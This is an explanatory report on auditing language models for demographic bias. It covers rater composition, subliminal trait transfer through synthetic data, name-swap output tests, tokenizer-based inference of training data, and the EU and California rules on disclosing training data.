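The translation software may be responsible for part of the penalty. AAL speakers had given an earlier set of its translations 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, and a reward model could give awkward text a lower score in any dialect. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of AAL texts and mainstream versions written by people, mostly tweets. Six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no significant preference. This test is also imperfect, because the texts had no request attached and reward models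 normally need one. The drop in accuracy is more useful to an auditor, but a firmer test would be to make mainstream sentences equally awkward and check whether accuracy falls as far. The team suspects that preference datasets contain too little AAL, which an auditor with access to the data could check by counting.

### Who the raters are

Raters often disagree about a chatbot's answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers on gender-related topics. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Raters gave different scores on the same quality for about 85% of the answers.

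Some of the disagreement was linked to participants' gender, race and politics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives 27% more than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and probably describe odds, so they don't mean that men's scores were 18% lower.

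Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models fine-tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those fine-tuned on men's. On emotional awareness, models scored 5.0 points better with ratings from liberals than with ratings from conservatives, and 4.7 points better with ratings from white participants than with ratings from Black participants. Whether the last two differences count as improvements for everyone depends on whose idea of emotional awareness the evaluation uses.

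The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. Each answer had about three raters, and when one found it toxic and two didn't, a majority vote discarded the toxic rating.

People in the same group often disagreed too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, so a developer can't rely on two women to represent the views of women in general. On some questions, background seems to matter little. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in short scenarios, and their inclination to favour a given trait was consistent across demographic groups. Rater background probably matters more for questions about insult and stereotype, so a developer should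 focus its recruiting on those.

A developer can reweight the ratings from an unrepresentative pool of raters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a method for ranking models that estimates separate adjustments for raters' age, ethnicity and politics, then weights the groups by their census shares. Suppose 90 younger and 10 older people compare two answers, and 70% of the younger raters but only 20% of the older ones prefer the first. Overall, 65% prefer it. If 40% of the bank's customers are older, weighting the two groups to match gives 50%, a tie. But with only ten older raters, the 20% figure has a margin of error of about 25 points, and reweighting can't reduce it.

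A cheaper idea is to have a language model stand in for the missing raters. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested model judges told to rate as a member of a particular group. The instruction shifted all of a judge's ratings up or down, and the direction wasn't reliably related to the group. On offensiveness, the more the instruction raised a judge's ratings, the further they moved from those of real people in the group (r = −0.93). An auditor shouldn't treat such ratings as representing anyone.

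### What to examine in a fine-tuning set

People can read a good part of a small fine-tuning set. An audit should cover these points:

1. Who wrote the examples, and how many each person wrote. If one loan officer wrote a third of the memos, the model may learn that officer's habits as the bank's.
2. Who rated the answers, how the developer recruited them, and which groups and dialects they know. The developer should keep each rater's individual choices, because the majority's verdict hides the dissent. Working conditions belong in the record as well. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under prolonged psychological strain come to favour answers that validate the user unconditionally. That is still a hypothesis, but recording how long people worked on distressing material would allow someone to test it.
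3. What instructions the writers and raters had, including earlier versions. A rule such as "prefer the more professional answer" could lead raters to mark down AAL without anyone intending it.
4. Which groups and dialects appear, and in what roles. Counts are a starting point, but the experiments with balanced biographies and with OLMo 3 show how little they can reveal about the effect on the model.
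5. Whether comparable cases get comparable answers. The auditor should match people on occupation as well as finances. In Gadhia and colleagues' stories, regard differed about ten times as much between teachers and mechanics as between women and men in the base model. For preference data, the auditor can swap the names in a sample of answers and ask new raters to choose again.
6. Which examples or ratings came from another model, and from which one.

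Auditors can check the first five points mainly by reading the data or asking the people who made it. The last requires a record from when the data was made, because hidden traits may not be visible in the text.

### Traits in a list of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a language model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

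1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning, even though an auditor who read every line of its fine-tuning data would have found only numbers.

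In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model. One proposed explanation is based on their shared starting parameters. Training the teacher to prefer cats changes its parameters in some direction, which slightly alters the numbers it produces. Training the student to imitate those numbers moves its parameters in a similar direction, so it also acquires the preference for cats. The same numbers would have a different effect on a model with different parameters. The signal seems to be concentrated in a few positions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that hiding the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens mostly stops the transfer.

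*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried the experiment between different models and found no transfer. After training on OLMo's numbers, Qwen named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. After training on Qwen's numbers, OLMo went from 1.5% to 1.7%.

Later work has weakened the condition without removing it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and how much their preference typically rose.

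| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base, but it is much stronger and more regular with one. According to work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer between model families also becomes possible when the data is ordinary prose on many subjects instead of lists of numbers. A bank's synthetic memos would be more like such prose than like the lists.

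Tang and colleagues studied preferences for animals, trees and colours, and Nief and colleagues added favourite bands. It is hard to judge how much this should worry a bank, because neither team tested whether distrust of a group of borrowers can be passed on in the same way. The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its replies when the test began with the same standing instruction as the fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% without it. They found no transfer when they fine-tuned all the parameters instead of a LoRA add-on. Tang and colleagues did find some transfer with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model.

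Filtering is a weak defence, since the original experiments removed every mention of the trait and it still transferred. Provenance records are more useful because they can show when the teacher and student models are related. Suppose a consultancy adapts an open-weight model, uses it to write 5,000 sample memos, and sells them to a bank that fine-tunes the same open-weight model. Reviewers may find nothing wrong with the memos, but hidden transfer is most likely when the two models share a base in this way. For each synthetic example, the supplier should record the model and version that wrote it, the base model, any further training, the standing instructions, and the filters applied to the output.

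Testing the teacher's answers for bias isn't a full substitute for a record of its training data. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences passed on very different amounts, depending on where in their training documents the preference appeared. The record therefore has to cover the teacher's training data, and the chain of earlier models that shaped that data can be long. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes that Alibaba used Qwen2 models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it.

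A bank without such records can use the same control as the researchers. It asks the unmodified base model to write memos for the same cases, fine-tunes a second copy on them, and compares the two systems. A difference larger than the ordinary variation between training runs would come from the consultancy's memos, even if nobody can see it in the text. But the comparison covers only the traits the bank thinks to measure, and the bank must know that a model wrote the memos. If its loan officers have been drafting with a chatbot for the past few years, some of its own archive is synthetic too, and probably nobody recorded which memos.

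## Testing outputs when the training data cannot be seen

A bank that fine-tunes two copies of a model and compares their memos is already testing outputs. It could also ignore the data and test only the system it plans to use, and there are strong reasons to do so. Skewed training data harms applicants only through the outputs of a model trained on it, such as a belittling memo or a refused loan. Counts in training data can also mislead, as they did for OLMo 3's stories about workers and for most rankings of patients by disease. An output test measures the combined effect of the web text, the raters, the fine-tuning and the bank's own instructions, including everything the developer keeps secret. The bank can run the test on its own forms without asking anyone's permission, and repeat it whenever the supplier replaces the model.

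### Changing only the name

The usual method is the matched prompt, in which an auditor changes one detail about a person and compares the answers. Economists developed it by sending employers fictitious CVs under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to fourteen language models:

1. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
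2. For each job they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.
3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. They set the temperature to zero, so that random sampling would not change the answers.
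5. They counted the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. Only the white candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs (b), and only the Black candidate in 443 (c). The gap in interview rates is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split:

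$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1396} \approx 186$$

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training reversed the gap, but they had only one model from 2023 and no access to any model's training data.

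An average gap can also hide how many individual answers changed. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race, since a small model may change a borderline answer when any word changes. An auditor can measure this instability by also replacing a name with another from the same group. If 12% of answers change after these swaps, race explains little of the 15%.

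### An audit with 1.9 billion data points

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) extended the method to 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of twelve tasks, such as judging a country's credibility or a company's financial risk. Each sentence had an X in place of the name. They supplied five random keywords each time to vary the sentences.

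Every sentence had to contain enough evidence for one correct label, whoever X was. In one, X publishes an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims don't hold up when partners try to verify them. The correct label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria. Inserting each name into every sentence for that name's tasks gave 9.9 million combinations. Repeating these across sixteen models, three languages and four prompt styles brought the total to 1.9 billion.

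The bias score compares each name with all the others in the same sentence:

$$s = \sum_{l} w_l\,P(l), \qquad \delta = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

P(l) is the probability the model gives to label l, and w_l is the label's value, such as 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible". The mean and standard deviation of s across all the names are μ and σ. Suppose a model gives "credible" a probability of 10% for the average country and 13% for Sweden, and σ is 0.05. Then s is 1.10 for the average country and 1.13 for Sweden, so Sweden's δ is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. The most probable label is "not credible" for both, so a high bias score doesn't necessarily mean any decision changed.

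Because a language model wrote the sentences, the team compared their scores with scores from real news articles, tweets, financial reports and fact-checked statements. Before scoring the real texts, they masked the names and had GPT-5.1 rewrite any details that gave the subject away. The correlation between scores from real and synthetic text was mostly above 0.8, though it fell as low as 0.57 for one model on fact-checked statements. These checks covered politicians, parties, companies and news outlets, but not countries.

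The table shows average scores for some of the groups.

| Names | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, by alignment | Centre to left: +0.040 | Right and far right: −0.052 |
| Politicians, by sex | Women: +0.075 | Men: −0.019 |
| Countries | Western industrialised: +0.277 | Global South: −0.053 |
| Companies, by region | Western: +0.045 | Global South: −0.023 |
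| Companies, by industry | Retail: +0.054 | Defence, pharmaceuticals, property: −0.044 |

Individual scores ranged much more widely, from −1.26 for North Korea to +0.82 for Google. Scores also depended on the task. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks and −0.427 on judging breaches of international law. Scores from Chinese or Russian prompts were less than half as large as those from English prompts, but the general pattern was the same.

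Larger models had somewhat stronger biases, with an average magnitude of 0.105 compared with 0.076 for smaller ones. Instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and answers) reduced the magnitude from 0.432 to 0.346 without changing which groups scored higher. On the team's scale, the effect of size is small and the effect of tuning is negligible. The tuning result is doubtful because the paper also gives 0.432 and 0.346 as figures for the variation between languages.

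Whether all this is bias is debatable. A careful analyst might want more evidence before believing a promise from North Korea than one from Sweden. Elbouanani and colleagues argue that the name shouldn't matter because each sentence already determines the label. But even with the best prompts, the models' F1 scores were only 0.65 to 0.78, which suggests that many labels, such as "moderate" or "high" risk, were open to argument. Accuracy hardly varied between most names, but the F1 score for North Korea was 0.10 below average. A bank that lends to companies could run the same test with its own borrowers' names and count how many risk ratings change.

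### Bias in ambiguous emergency calls

A name or description can influence an answer more when the facts leave the answer open. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models assign emergency calls to one of five priority levels. They wrote two versions of each of fifteen scenarios. Some versions added Islamic dress or a Muslim name, some described a suspect as a Black man, and some changed a person's sex. Each model answered every version 30 times in each of two languages, for a total of 19,800 answers.

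In the six scenarios that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the added detail shifted the priority by an average of only 0.015 levels. The other nine, which included loitering and an abandoned bag, had an average shift of 0.207 levels and accounted for all 34 shifts of half a level or more. The paper sorts the scenarios after presenting their results, which makes its significance test look stronger than it is. But the grouping isn't arbitrary, because it separates all the scenarios with violence in progress from the rest.

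The direction of the shift varied by scenario. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 levels in English when he left a backpack at a subway station, but lowered it by 0.233 when he loitered near a monument, mainly because of large drops in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a few other models. In Mandarin, gender effects were about twice as large as in English, and race effects were about half as large.

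The race result is hard to interpret. Describing a man who followed the caller home as Black lowered the priority by 0.220 levels in English, but the comparison version did not describe him. Adding a version with "a white man" would show whether the models responded to his race or to any description of him.

A bank's equivalent of an ambiguous call is a borderline file. Suppose that 10% of files are borderline, and that changing the applicant's name shifts the approval rate by 10 percentage points for those files and not at all for the rest. A random sample would show a gap of only one percentage point. The bank should include many borderline files in its test and report their results separately.

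### Fair decisions with unequal reasons

A test that uses the right files can still miss unfair treatment if it measures the wrong part of the answer. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications. One version included the income level and minority share of the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other included the same details for a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions.

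Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was white instead. Mistral 7B refused the two versions at nearly equal rates almost everywhere, so a test of decisions alone would have found little wrong with it. But when it refused both versions of a New York application, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the Hispanic versions and 7.7% of the white ones. An applicant refused for "other" reasons doesn't know what to correct before applying again.

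A model adapted for finance cited credit history as a reason for denial more often in some minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit information. This omission may also have inflated the differences, because the models had less financial evidence and were given the neighbourhood's minority share explicitly.

### Associations inside the model

Some researchers look inside the model for associations that its answers don't reveal. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) measures how the internal activity of three small models differs between sentences by self-described experts and novices. The difference gives a direction that represents expertise. Fuentes and Mueller then asked the models work questions on behalf of users who mentioned their race, sex or income, and measured how far the activity moved in that direction.

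These details changed the internal expertise score even when the answers stayed at about the same reading level. For example, Gemma-2-2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Steering the models along the same direction changed how often they recommended hiring job candidates, so the representation can affect decisions. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests understate the associations in a model.

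The hiring experiment supports this conclusion less well than the main text suggests. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or sex, but according to the appendix, neither did the internal scores. The evidence for hidden differences therefore comes from the work questions, which use reading level, a narrow measure of how a model treats someone. A hidden association may never affect a real answer, but fine-tuning could change that, so a bank that trains the model on its own memos should test it again afterward.

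### When the user is the person affected

Hiring and loan tests describe someone to the model in the third person. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this approach because people increasingly ask models for advice directly. A model that rates male and female applicants equally may still give women vaguer advice on negotiating a salary. The paper proposes sending the same request from different apparent users, whose identity the model can infer from a name, writing style or explicit statement.

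They tried this in Spanish with Chilean names that suggest high or low social status, asking three models for advice on nine subjects. Most differences were small and not significant, but the clearest were in advice about employment. GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names, while Qwen-2.5 wrote more positively to those with low-status names. Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The employment result needs to be replicated because the team compared many subjects and measures without correcting for all of them together.

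This criticism matters less for a memo-writing tool used by loan officers than for a chatbot that answers customers. The bank would need to test the chatbot with the names, dialects and spelling its customers use.

### A gap without a cause

Output tests cover only the prompts someone tried. If a bank swaps the names in 300 files and no recommendation changes, the true rate of change in similar files is probably below 1% (roughly 3 divided by 300). That estimate doesn't apply to files in another language or to applicants whose letters mention a disability.

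When a test finds a gap, it doesn't identify the cause. The "compensatory testing" in MAS's draft guidelines has the same limit. Without access to the data, the easiest repair is to tell the model to be fair. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1. A general instruction not to discriminate increased Qwen2.5's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. The instructions might work better in the chat format these models were trained on, which the team didn't use, but the bank would have to test each one.

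### Estimating the language mix from a tokenizer

Outsiders can learn something about hidden training data from the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Many developers of closed models publish it because customers pay by the token. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, which in English are mostly letters. It finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text, merges it into one token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore depends on the text in the sample.

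Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from that order. Suppose a sample contains only English and Spanish, and three letter pairs have these invented frequencies per 1,000 pairs:

| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 1 |
| d + e | 5 | 25 |
| i + n | 22 | 8 |

If the tokenizer merged "th" first, then "th" was at least as frequent as "de" in the whole sample. With α as the share of English,

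$$30\alpha + 1(1-\alpha) \ge 5\alpha + 25(1-\alpha)$$

so α is at least 0.49. If it merged "de" next, ahead of "in", the same reasoning shows that α is at most 0.50. A real tokenizer supplies thousands of such constraints, and the team's program finds the shares that violate them least.

On tokenizers the team trained themselves, their estimates were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points for a mixture of five languages and about 1.3 points for five kinds of English source, such as books and web pages. The team then estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with about 1% for GPT-2's. For the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude, they estimated that about 60% of the text was computer code.

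The estimates for commercial models are less certain than the controlled tests suggest. In those tests, the team's reference text came from the same sources as the text used to train the tokenizers, but nobody outside a company can confirm such a match for its model. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of a poor match on a newer method that estimates the frequency of individual tokens. The method's average error was about 3% in the best cases and 24% with the worst-matched reference text.

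A developer may also train the tokenizer and the model on different text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek among the models whose tokenizers were trained on the models' pretraining data. GPT-3, however, reused GPT-2's tokenizer, which was trained on the WebText collection. An auditor who studied that tokenizer would have learned nothing about the Common Crawl text that made up most of GPT-3's training data.

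Tokenizers can also provide evidence that a developer used a particular dataset. If an obscure username appears thousands of times on one forum and almost nowhere else, and the tokenizer has a token for it, the forum was probably in the text used to train the tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) built a test on such rare tokens. It outperformed the best earlier method overall, but not always when very few false accusations were acceptable. They also cite work in which many tests that query the model rather than the tokenizer did little better than guessing.

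A Singaporean bank could use a model's tokenizer to estimate how much Tamil or Malay text the supplier collected, then test the model more thoroughly in a language with a tiny share. Dialects are much harder to estimate. African American Language, for example, accounts for well under 1% of the documents in open corpora, which is less than the 1.3-point error in estimating the shares of different kinds of English source. A tokenizer's list of common letter sequences also cannot show whether the text described Tamil speakers with respect or contempt.

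## What the law makes developers disclose about training data

Two laws now make developers disclose some information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their datasets.

Much of the debate over these laws has been about copyright, but officials also cite fairness. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists among the summary's purposes helping companies that build on a model to "assess the diversity of the data" and take steps against discrimination. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), California argues in court that its law helps people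 judge where a system's biases might come from.

### The two rules compared

The European duty covers every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those that release models free under open licences. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before enforcement began.

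AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since the start of 2022. It covers anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California or substantially modifies one, including by fine-tuning. The law has no size threshold. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify other developers' models to check whether the law covers them.

The California law probably doesn't cover a memo writer used only by a bank's loan officers, but it could cover a chatbot the bank fine-tunes for its Californian customers. In Europe, the bank would have to change a model much more heavily to count as its provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and fine-tuning on a few thousand loan memos takes far less.

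| Field | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | By the model's launch, with updates after further training | Before each release or substantial modification |
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for text, images, audio and video | Number of data points, as a range or estimate |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Sources or owners |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small firms) | Sources or owners |
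| Languages and people | Languages; demographic features if the information is "readily available" | No specific field |
| Filtering | Measures against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |
| Human labels and ratings | A narrative description | Types of label |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used any |
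| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself; the state would probably sue under its Unfair Competition Law |

The European form requires more detail about sources, but the provider does not have to disclose how much text came from each one. A model trained mostly on Common Crawl and a model that took only a tenth of its text from there could have identical entries. The form's size ranges are also broad. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold difference.

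Missing information about filters is a more serious gap for a fairness audit. The template's section on illegal content expressly excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing text to make a model more capable. That exclusion would cover most of the quality classifiers that score African American Language below mainstream English. A provider can therefore complete every mandatory field without mentioning the step that may have removed most of a dialect from the data. Under AB 2013, developers must address cleaning and its purpose, but they can do so in one sentence.

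### One published summary, read for fairness

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page form dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the European market. OpenAI discloses that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including text from Common Crawl, and that it collected some of the data as late as August 2026. The table compares OpenAI's answers with what an auditor would ask.

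| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Which social groups appear in the text, and how does it describe them? | None |
| Which languages does it contain? | Many, with "strong English coverage"; no percentages |
| Which dialects does it contain? | None |
| Which websites did the crawler copy? | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources; no names |
| What did the filters remove? | Filtering for "quality and safety"; no word lists, thresholds or removal rates |
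| Who wrote the example answers? | OpenAI, its vendors and "experienced professionals"; no numbers, countries or instructions |
| Who rated the model's answers? | None |
| Which models wrote synthetic data? | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |

Only the last answer is specific enough to use. Traits can pass from one model to another through data that look harmless, so an auditor who finds an odd bias in Astra at least knows three earlier models to test for it. For GPT-5.5, the auditor can go back one more step, using OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). On languages, the percentages that outside researchers (Hayase and colleagues) estimated from earlier tokenizers are more useful to an auditor than the official form's "strong English coverage".

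OpenAI's entry on websites names only kinds of site, which appears to fall short of the template. The template requires a list of domain names, which the provider can attach as a file. The AI Office can demand corrections. No other field could show whose writing a model learned from. An auditor could search the list for newspapers with mostly Black readers or forums that deaf people run, though small forums might still be missing because the rule ranks domains by size.

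OpenAI's California disclosure, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is much shorter. It covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs and names no dataset. On filtering, it states only that OpenAI uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. It also reports that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018, whereas the company's European form says the crawled data starts in about March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else had copied, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

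Anthropic's first California filing was similarly general. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), both companies kept close to the statute's phrase "high-level summary". Goodwin expects other developers to model their own filings on these two.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, wants the courts to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. It argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the wording is too vague, and that the state would be taking its trade secrets without compensation. In January 2026 it told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports.

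Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely than political speech. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires that it be likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had not identified a specific secret that a summary would expose.

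The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the statute calls for a high-level summary but leaves its twelve topics open-ended. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional question will remain open whichever side wins. Developers must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime.

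The result may matter less for fairness than it seems, because a few general paragraphs may satisfy the law even if California wins. But if xAI wins on broad grounds, a future law requiring developers to disclose retention rates by dialect would be harder to defend in court.

### Article 10 and high-risk systems

The disclosure rules require developers to describe their data but not to look for bias in it. Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers to look for bias if the Act classes their system as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, screens job applicants or decides admission to schools. An AI tool that writes memos recommending whether to approve a personal loan would probably qualify.

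Under Article 10, the provider of such a system must:

- record where the data came from and why someone originally collected them
- document how it labelled, cleaned and otherwise prepared them
- examine them for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data and how to fill them.

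The datasets must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that an early draft required data to be free of errors, not just as free of them as possible. They think the softer wording recognizes that bias depends on context and that nobody can eliminate it from a general-purpose model.

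This is close to the data audit the bank could do of its own loan memos. If the bank builds the memo writer and puts it into service, it counts as the system's provider and the duty falls on the bank. It is less clear how far the duty extends to the pretraining corpus, because the bank cannot examine text it has never seen. The Act partly addresses this by requiring separate, unpublished documentation. The model's developer must tell companies that build on the model what type of data it was trained on, where the data came from and how the developer curated it. The AI Office can ask for more, including the developer's methods for detecting identifiable biases. A European bank should request the information it is entitled to before reading the public summary, which is likely to contain less.

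Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that year, part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The general duties on model developers are in force, but the specific duty to look for bias does not apply until those dates.

Checking for bias often requires knowing who belongs to which group, but European data protection law restricts the processing of information about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception that lets a provider use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. The provider must limit access to the data and must not share them with other parties. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias and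 record why it needed them. The 2026 amendments extended the exception beyond providers of high-risk systems, so a deployer testing a purchased model can also use it.

A lender could use the exception to check whether its memos describe Muslim applicants more coldly, provided it had tried name-swapping first and could explain why that was not enough. It doesn't need the exception to compare applicants by sex or age, which are outside the restricted categories, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

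### A different idea of bias in Washington

The US government buys AI under rules that also use the word "unbiased", but with another meaning. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The Office of Management and Budget followed in December with memorandum M-26-04, which tells agencies how to apply the order when they buy language models. It sets two principles:

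- *Truth-seeking*: the model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality*: developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies must obtain a few documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy, a model or data card (a short description of the system or its data) and guidance for users, along with a way to report bad answers. For some purchases, agencies may also ask how the vendor trained and tested the model. Under the executive order, the government must avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. A vendor can therefore comply without providing any count of groups, dialects or raters.

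The two ideas of bias can conflict. OLMo's preference training raised the share of women in its stories about workers far above their share in the training text. An auditor who wants an even split might welcome part of that change, while a federal buyer might see a developer imposing a view. One complaint in the executive order is that a model changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. A model that praises men more warmly in memos than women with the same finances has no obvious ideology, so a test for partisan answers would probably miss the difference. The truth-seeking principle is a better argument against such memos, since at least one of the two descriptions must be inaccurate.

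### What developers publish by choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores large developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average fell from 58 in the previous edition to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall comes from new indicators and newly included companies, so it doesn't mean that every developer withdrew information. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The index predates the enforcement of the European rules. Because it scores disclosure rather than fairness, a developer with a badly skewed corpus could score well by documenting it.

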